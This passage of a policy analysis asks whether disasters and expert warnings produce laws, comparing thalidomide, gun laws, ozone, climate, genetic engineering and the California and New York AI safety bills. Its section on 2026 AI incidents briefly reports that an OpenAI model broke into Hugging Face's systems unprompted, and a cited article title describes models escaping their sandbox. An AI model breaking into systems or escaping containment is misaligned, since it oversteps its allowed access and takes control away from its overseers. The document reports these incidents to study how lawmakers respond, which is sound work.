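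The crisis also helped change who was in power. Democrats won the presidency and large majorities in Congress in November 2008, and the final Senate vote on Dodd-Frank was 60 to 39, with only three Republicans in favour. The drug law, which passed without a vote against it, is therefore stronger evidence than Dodd-Frank that a disaster can persuade opponents.

### Background checks after Sandy Hook

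On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and the whole country learned of it within hours. Polls found that around 90% of Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers. President Barack Obama wanted a law, and the senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed one that would extend checks to sales at gun shows and online but exempt transfers between relatives and friends.

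On 17 April 2013 the proposal won 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Most Republicans and five Democrats voted against it. Four of those Democrats came from states that Obama had lost a few months before, and the fifth, the majority leader Harry Reid, voted no so that he could bring the proposal back later.

The 90% figure was probably a poor guide to what voters would do. When Gallup asked after the vote whether the Senate should have passed the measure, 65% said yes and 29% said no. In 2016, Maine's voters narrowly rejected background checks on most private gun sales, and Nevada's voters approved them by less than one percentage point. Campaigns against those measures gave voters arguments that a one-sentence poll question leaves out. Opponents of gun control were also better organised than supporters and more likely to base their vote on the issue, so senators had more to fear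 from them.

Congress did pass a gun law in June 2022, a month after gunmen killed 10 people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The Senate passed it 65 to 33. The law added checks on buyers under 21 and paid for mental health care, school security and state programmes that let courts temporarily remove guns from dangerous people. It did not require checks on all private sales.

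The 2022 bill restricted gun owners much less, and John Cornyn, a senior Texas Republican, had negotiated it with the party leader's support. Only two of the 15 Republicans who voted for it faced re-election that year. The two massacres came ten days apart and followed a decade of others, which fits the finding that repeated events have more effect than a single one. But the bill's narrower scope was probably decisive, because repeated shootings had not produced 60 votes for broader background checks.

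### The AI incidents of 2026

An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling it to. When the company disclosed this on 21 July 2026, people who already feared losing control of AI saw it as a warning. They saw the website hacks that Hawley and Blumenthal cited in September the same way.

Congress responded to the incident but passed no law, and the main bills stalled. The FRONTIER Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its sponsors had published a draft in June, so the incident can't have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in early September. House Democrats met in private to discuss AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a briefing with experts.

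It may be too soon to judge. Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years, and some of the laws described here took much longer than the four and a half months that had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

| Event | What supporters had ready | What Congress did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide story (July 1962) | A weakened bill | Passed a stronger one | 3 months |
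| *Exxon Valdez* (March 1989) | Deadlocked bills | Passed the Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Hedge fund rescue (September 1998) | A list of questions | Barred the regulator from acting | 1 month |
| Lehman's failure (September 2008) | Ideas, but no full draft | Passed the Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months |
| Sandy Hook (December 2012) | An agreed amendment | Voted it down | 4 months |
| Buffalo and Uvalde (May 2022) | Older proposals | Passed a narrower law | 1 month |

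Still, the incidents were mild compared with the others in this table. Nobody is known to have died, and the main victim was a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of. Like the nuclear industry in 1979, an AI company can present such an incident as proof that its checks work, since it found the problem and told the public. Public opinion hardly moved, with about as many Americans thinking AI was developing too fast in September as in February.

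Their technical nature probably mattered too, though less by itself. In 2008, people understood losing a job or a house, even though few understood derivatives. A break-in by an AI model produces no pictures and can be explained in several ways. One person may blame the maker's inability to control the model, and another may blame ordinary poor security, which would call for a different law.

The approaching election is a weaker excuse for inaction. The House passed the final drug bill a month before the 1962 midterms, and Congress passed the 2022 gun law less than five months before that year's. An election can even help a bill pass if members are afraid to go home without acting. In 2026 the House left for its recess without a vote, which suggests few members felt that fear over AI.

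The president's position looks more important. Kennedy, Obama and Joe Biden all supported the laws that Congress passed in 1962, 2010 and 2022, although presidential support wasn't enough after Sandy Hook. In 1998 the administration opposed new rules on derivatives, and it won despite the hedge fund's near-collapse. In September 2026 Trump opposed the calls for limits on AI. A larger AI incident might not produce a federal law unless it changed his mind or persuaded two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

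### Whether anyone should count on a disaster

Birkland's work shows that many disasters did not lead to laws. Looking back from famous laws for their causes turns up plenty of disasters but misses these cases, so it is fairer to start with disasters and count how many led to laws. The six cases in the table are not a random sample either, so the fact that four of them led to laws cannot be used to estimate the odds for AI.

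The thalidomide scandal clearly strengthened the text of the law, but even in this case nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. McFadyen thought that Congress would probably have passed nothing. However, the Judiciary Committee had nearly finished its compromise when the *Post* story appeared, so a weak law might have passed anyway.

Laws passed in a crisis may also be bad. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1962 law an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It argues that the law entrenched animal testing, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 in the decade after. Critics blamed the law for slowing research and raising prices.

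The law was meant to stop drugs that didn't work, and some of the missing drugs would not have worked, so the figures can't show how many useful drugs patients lost. "Panic" is also a poor description of a bill senators had debated for more than a year. The criticism fits the Patriot Act better, because Congress passed it long before the official commission on the attacks explained in 2004 what had gone wrong.

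If Congress tends to pass whatever is ready, the stalled AI bills could matter even if none passes soon. After a serious accident, members would probably start from the FRONTIER Act or one of its rivals, and any flaw in that bill could become law within weeks. Sponsors therefore have good reason to settle difficult details now, such as which models to cover and who can order a developer to stop.

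The hardest objection is that some harms leave no time for a response. Every law in the table came after damage that the country could survive. The national security survey included a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people, and a law passed three months after such an event would come too late for its victims. Other harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs, may never produce a sudden moment. Relying on a holy heck moment therefore means hoping for an accident that moves Congress to act but that the country can recover from.

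The thalidomide case offers supporters of AI regulation some hope, because it moved Congress even though most of the harm happened abroad. Doctors identified only about 17 affected babies in the United States, and some of their mothers had taken thalidomide from other countries. Americans were alarmed that the drug had come so close to approval. An AI accident abroad or a narrow escape at home might have a similar effect, but only if the victims were as easy to recognise.

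## Expert warnings on ozone, climate and genetic engineering

Scientists warned of the dangers of ozone loss, climate change and genetic engineering before there were any victims, with very different results. The ozone warning led to a binding treaty within 13 years. Congress has never passed a general limit on carbon dioxide, and it has repealed much of the one large climate law it passed. The biologists who first worried about genetic engineering got safety guidelines, then helped defeat the bills that would have turned those guidelines into law.

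### Ozone: from a theory to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are non-toxic and were cheap to make, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer.

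DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company first responded to concern about the ozone layer by helping to pay for research, asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and promising to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

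CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in other products, because other propellants and pump sprays already existed. In 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other companies followed before any federal rule required it. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to restrict substances without waiting for proof of harm, if it could reasonably expect them to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The next year, federal agencies banned CFCs in most aerosols.

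The scientific case then seemed to weaken. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but in its 1982 and 1983 reports it lowered that estimate to 2% to 4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in further rules, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs or natural causes were responsible. The "hole" nevertheless alarmed the public in a way that a gradual decline had not. In September 1986 DuPont said it would support an international limit on CFCs. In June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge a strong treaty. That September, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would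 halve CFC production by the end of the century. President Ronald Reagan backed the treaty over the objections of some of his own officials, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0.

### Whether science or profit moved DuPont

The measurements that firmly tied chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole came out just after governments signed the treaty, and a year after DuPont changed its position. These dates don't fit very well with the companies' later claim that they had simply followed the science.

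Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to DuPont's financial interests. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices, after inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few competitors could make them. But customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. The price rise would be easy to absorb because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. A worldwide limit would also apply to DuPont's European rivals, which had kept selling CFCs for aerosols when American producers could not.

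Profit doesn't explain the timing of DuPont's change of position either. CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes by then. Yet the company helped organise opposition when the EPA proposed wider restrictions in 1980. By 1986, scientists had discovered the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation had grown. The EPA already had the power to act, so opponents could not protect CFCs by stalling a bill in Congress. DuPont's scientists also ran atmospheric models that year, using the latest growth in CFC sales, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

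The best evidence that science mattered comes from March 1988. On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical Greenpeace report. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. The market for substitutes can't have changed much in those three weeks. However, Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont's managers knew the panel's findings would bring faster regulation, and that they had been preparing to switch since 1986.

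The most plausible account combines the two explanations: scientific evidence created the threat of regulation, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a treaty more attractive to DuPont than fighting regulation. But DuPont did not control what followed. Congress taxed the extra profits it made as CFCs became scarcer and limited some of its substitutes, and electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying a replacement from DuPont.

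### Climate: stronger evidence and weaker law

Climate scientists also gave early warnings. In 1977 the National Research Council reported that burning much more coal and other fossil fuels could eventually warm the atmosphere by 6°C. On 23 June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the warming of recent years was more than natural variation. Many of his colleagues thought it was too early to be so certain, but few doubted that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Over the following decades, scientists came to agree almost unanimously that humans were causing the warming.

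Climate change was far harder to remedy than ozone depletion, which called for replacing one family of chemicals. Fossil fuels supplied more than 80% of American energy, and in 1988 the alternatives were expensive or, like nuclear power, unpopular. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would lack the conditions that had favoured ozone policy, because its costs would fall heavily on particular industries while its benefits would be spread widely.

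That July the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on the climate treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. The senators opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that would bind rich countries without also setting commitments for developing ones over the same period. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it.

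The 95 senators who voted for the nonbinding resolution included John Kerry and others who wanted action on climate, so the vote did not mean that all 95 rejected the science. Fairness between countries cannot fully explain the vote either, because the Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. Senators were probably less willing to accept such a concession when the treaty affected coal, oil and cars instead of coolants.

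Congress came closest to a general limit in 2009. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. Some large companies, including DuPont, had joined environmental groups in asking for such a system. The House passed the bill by 219 to 212. Democrats held 60 Senate seats for several months, but some of their senators came from states that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

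### What lobbying did to Waxman-Markey

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the Waxman–Markey bill, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, estimated the effect of this lobbying. They first had to identify which companies would gain or lose from the bill, without relying on what the companies said.

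The two economists tracked the bill's chances using the price in a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would become law. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains that they checked whether each company's shares rose or fell when those chances improved. For example, if a company's shares fall by 0.2% whenever the bill's chances rise by 10 percentage points, investors seem to expect the bill to cost the company about 2% of its value.

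Meng and Rode combined these estimates with lobbying records and used a game-theoretic model to calculate how much each side's spending had changed the odds. They estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, and they value this 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage. This implies that the whole bill would have prevented about $460 billion in damage, since 13% of that is $60 billion.

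Companies likely to gain from the climate regulation spent more on lobbying than those likely to lose, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute, but the lobbying of the likely losers, who included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, was more effective. Meng and Rode told Carbon Brief, in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, that their data could not show why. Perhaps the losers were better organised or better informed. They were also defending existing policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues found to be a large advantage on most issues.

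This is a much better measure of lobbying than total dollars spent, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the lobbying. The estimated 55% chance of passing without it depends on the model, and the stock prices cover only publicly traded companies. Even if the estimate is right, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying, compared with 58% with it, so lobbying accounts for less than a quarter of the bill's chance of failing.

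The researchers also found that each extra dollar of lobbying had less effect than the one before. They suggest that sponsors could improve a future bill's chances by choosing more carefully which companies get free permits. That would compensate the opponents who can do the most damage to the bill, though it would also reward them for being a threat.

### From the economists' statement to the reversals of 2026

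In January 2019 a group of prominent economists called for a carbon tax, with the revenue going back to households in equal payments. The first signatories included 27 Nobel laureates and all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve, from both parties. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed. Unlike most expert groups, they agreed on a policy as well as on the problem, but Congress never voted on the proposal.

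The group that organised the statement had ExxonMobil, BP and Shell among its founding members. In 2021 Greenpeace UK released a secretly filmed interview in which an Exxon lobbyist said that a carbon tax was not going to happen, but that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Exxon's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position, but a company risks little by supporting a law it expects to fail.

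Congress did pass a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It mostly paid companies and households to use cleaner energy, so many businesses stood to gain. Democrats used the budget process to avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

In July 2025 Republicans used budget reconciliation, the same process that had passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, to end many of the act's tax credits early. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time. In February the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the limits on vehicle emissions based on it. States and environmental groups sued. The federal government now does less to limit emissions than it did in 2022, although the evidence of warming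 has grown stronger since. Passing a statute did not protect the subsidies, even though many of the new factories they supported were in Republican districts.

### Genetic engineering: a pause, then guidelines

By the early 1970s biologists could join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist feared that the altered bacteria could spread cancer, and Mertz dropped the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

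In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the research should resume under safety rules. They left military and human uses of the technique out of the discussion, which limited the meeting to questions biologists could answer. Critics have since objected that this also excluded people with wider concerns.

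The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that matched precautions to the suspected danger. The lowest level required ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, but the rules didn't apply to private companies.

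Many people expected Congress to fill this gap. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some form of federal law would come, and saw its scope as the main open question. Members introduced at least a dozen bills. One major bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached the floor (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee on health, wrote in his early 1978 memo *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the subcommittees, the White House, the NIH and most scientists had always agreed that the guidelines should apply to everyone. By his account, the bills stalled because members kept adding amendments on administrative details. Universities lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules, and environmental groups lobbied against one. Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the main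 Senate bill, wanted towns to be free to set stricter rules, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

Zimmerman was promoting a new bill, so he had reason to exaggerate the agreement. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes a more divided Congress, in which some members wanted heavy penalties and others trusted scientists to regulate themselves. Both accounts could be true if members agreed on the safety standards but not on who should enforce them.

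### How the scientists came to oppose a law

In the spring of 1977, many researchers were asking Congress for legislation. Fields explains in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they preferred a single national standard to the separate rules that Cambridge, Massachusetts, and other university towns had begun writing. Kennedy's bill instead proposed an 11-member national commission, including six non-biologists, that would license laboratories and set the standards. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that violations could bring fines of up to $10,000 a day. By August, the leaders of several scientific societies were fighting the bill.

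Scientists had also learned more about the risk. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts thought it very unlikely that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. Roy Curtiss, who had helped write the guidelines, came to regard experiments with that strain as harmless, according to the library's description of his 1977 letter.

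In a letter to Senator Harrison Schmitt, Berg (1979) called himself "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to any federal, state or local law on the research. Four years of data had convinced him that his early concerns were no longer justified. He complained that local committees spent months reviewing experiments they did not understand, and that leading scientists were moving their work abroad. He wrote that he and his colleagues had wanted to raise a question in 1974, not to declare an emergency, and that journalists, activists and politicians had then taken over the issue.

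Some scientists had money at stake too. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and Cohen became a prominent opponent of legislation. Cohen said at the time that he would not gain personally from the patent. Yi shows that commercial plans and the campaign against a law overlapped, but the overlap doesn't prove that one caused the other. Berg, who had reservations about the patent, opposed a law just as firmly.

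Experts who raise an alarm may not support the resulting law. The biologists who warned about genetic engineering had asked for a short pause and rules they could revise as they learned more. Congress was considering licences, inspectors and fines, which would have been harder to undo.

### Whether the guidelines replaced a law

At first the guidelines increased the demand for legislation. Most of the bills came after June 1976, partly because the guidelines drew attention to the private laboratories they did not cover. This suggests that voluntary or partial rules do not always relieve the pressure for a law.

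The gap then narrowed as other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they paid for and most companies said they would comply voluntarily. In late 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over private laboratories, which Fredrickson saw as a possible alternative to a new law. Several states and towns also passed their own rules. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists Maryland, New York and six municipalities.

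Fear was fading in the same years, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. By 1981 the NIH had exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain. A 1980 Senate bill would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work, and even this got no action. Voluntary compliance had not given the government a complete list of private experiments, so the bill's failure suggests that lower concern was important.

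Compliance was not perfect. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the results for about a month after discovering the mistake, and the university investigated only after rumours spread. The material was eventually destroyed, and nobody was harmed. Inspections required by law might have caught the breach sooner, but the danger turned out to be very small. Three decades of research produced no new epidemic, so a law was probably unnecessary, although members of Congress could not have known that in 1977.

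In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar and published the *Asilomar AI Principles*. As at the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, people who worked on the technology raised the concern themselves. But the AI principles were harder to enforce. The NIH could withhold money from most of the important genetic engineering laboratories, whereas private investors fund frontier AI, and no single funder could impose the principles on every developer. The biologists could also test their main fear directly, for example by checking whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Researchers have no equally simple test of whether a future AI model would escape human control.

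### Which conditions separate the three cases

| | Ozone | Climate | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Incomplete until after the treaty | Strong, and growing | Moved towards low risk |
| What experts asked for | Limits on CFCs, then an end to them | Much less use of fossil fuels | A pause, then guidelines |
| Who would pay | CFC makers and users, a little each | Fossil fuel industries and most consumers | Laboratories |
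| Substitutes | Identified, but expensive | Expensive for decades | Weakened bacteria for many experiments |
| What industry did | Opposed limits, then backed a treaty | Split | Mostly complied voluntarily |
| Federal result | A treaty, and a law to carry it out | Subsidies, then repeal of many | No law |

Expert agreement does not explain why some of these warnings led to binding law and others did not. Agreement was strongest on climate, where binding federal policy is weakest, and governments signed the ozone treaty while scientists were still arguing about the Antarctic hole. Agreement may be necessary for a law, since the bills on genetic engineering lost support as experts became less worried, but it is clearly not enough.

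The cost of the remedy and the position of industry fit the results better. Substitutes alone may not be enough, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper before the reversals of 2025 and 2026. It may matter who sells the substitute. DuPont could profit from a ban on CFCs because it could also make their replacements, whereas a coal mine can't switch to making solar panels and would have to close if coal were banned.

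In December 2020 Congress voted to cut the production and use of hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, by 85% over 15 years, and Donald Trump signed the law. HFCs had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and car air conditioners. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Companies already had newer coolants to sell, and Courthouse News reported that industry leaders, environmental groups and members of both parties had championed the law. The same Congress did not vote on a carbon tax. The science of warming was the same for both proposals, so something else must explain why only one became law, and industry support is a strong candidate. But the HFC law was also much narrower, and it passed as part of a huge spending bill that Congress needed to keep the government running.

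Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most. If each of the five conditions in the table is either favourable or unfavourable, there are 32 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most three. Anything true only of ozone could explain its success, including a frightening image, Reagan's support, an agency that already had the power to act, and the less partisan Congress of the 1980s. The cases are also famous ones, not a random sample. Tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol would be harder tests, because their makers fought regulation for decades but still became subject to binding rules.

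## Why California and New York passed AI safety laws

California offers a closer comparison than ozone, climate or genetic engineering. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, but a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's. Democrats controlled the legislature both times, and many of the same companies and campaigners took part. A factor that stayed the same can't by itself explain why only the second bill became law.

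### What SB 1047 asked of developers

The first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the later bill, before training a model, a developer needed safety protocols, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would check compliance, and a new state board would set the auditing standards. If a model caused harm, fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it (about $10 million for the cheapest models covered), or 30% for repeat offences.

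Experts disagreed about the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters, and Elon Musk also backed it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made some, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

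Both sides of the debate over SB 1047 also had polls. The AI Policy Institute found that 59% of Californians supported the bill in July 2024 and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce reported 28% support and 46% opposition, but its question included warnings that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars and that companies might leave the state. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, claimed "overwhelming public support" in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Most Californians had probably heard little about the bill, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

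Legislators were less divided. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1, according to California Compute, a website sympathetic to it. In the final votes that August, about three-quarters of those voting in each chamber supported the bill.

Newsom (2024) argued in the veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The governor also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model and was not sufficiently based on evidence. But Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Newsom also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, which gave the governor a reason to worry about driving them away. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber,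 thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

### How the second bill shrank

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

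The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report favoured requiring developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. It also favoured whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of safety practices. It compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had hidden what they knew about lung cancer.

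Senator Scott Wiener's second bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July, Wiener added disclosure requirements based on the experts' report, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

Amendments then weakened the bill on 5 September, eight days before the final vote. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening to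 lobbying by the technology industry.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Before release | Assess the risk, and don't release if it is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
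| Independent audits | Every year | None, but must disclose any outside evaluation |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Oversight | A new state board | Existing state agencies |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Computing providers | Must check certain customers | No such duty |

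More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including labour unions, children's charities and AI safety groups. Nine opposed it or wanted changes, most of them business or technology associations. Yet the September amendments mostly moved the bill towards what the nine wanted. Unequal resources may explain this, as may the sponsors' belief that Newsom would veto anything stronger. Wiener later said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign".

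Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. It wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, and praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. A law that requires what a company already does costs the company little and stops competitors from saving money by doing less. CalChamber and two technology associations still wanted amendments. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, although it is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could face it.

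The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The margin was very close to SB 1047's, so the legislature was about as willing to regulate in 2024 as in 2025. The main difference was that Newsom signed SB 53. In his signing statement, he called it a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports.

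### New York adopts much of California's law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, while California's experts were finishing their report. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the assembly member whom Leading the Future later spent heavily to keep out of Congress. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and fines could have reached $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

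In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. These "chapter amendments" let the governor rewrite a bill without having to defend a veto. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) notes that no law makes legislators keep the promise, but that they always have. Governor Kathy Hochul had used chapter amendments on about one in seven bills, more than any previous governor.

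Hochul's opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York (2025). The sponsors rejected it, and for a time neither side would compromise, but legislators eventually won some changes. Developers still have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will receive the reports. But the agreement removed the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences. The main duties now apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

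Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. In her approval message, she said the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). That explains a request for clearer definitions better than a 90% cut in fines. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Some safety advocates said the changes had considerably weakened the bill, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

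California's law may have helped New York's bill become law. In October 2025 MultiState, which tracks state legislation, repeated its prediction that Newsom's signature would give Hochul political cover to sign. It also pointed out that similar laws would weaken the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state rules. But California's law also gave Hochul a weaker text to propose instead. The final amendments became law in March 2026.

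Illinois then went further than either state. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires large developers to undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). He signed it two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted the law.

### Colorado's law never took effect

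Colorado passed a broad AI law before California or New York did, but that law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent biased results when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but called for revisions before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Legislators later moved the start date from February to June 2026.

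In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI bias law. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while allowing some efforts to promote diversity. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, all asked for a pause in the case. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

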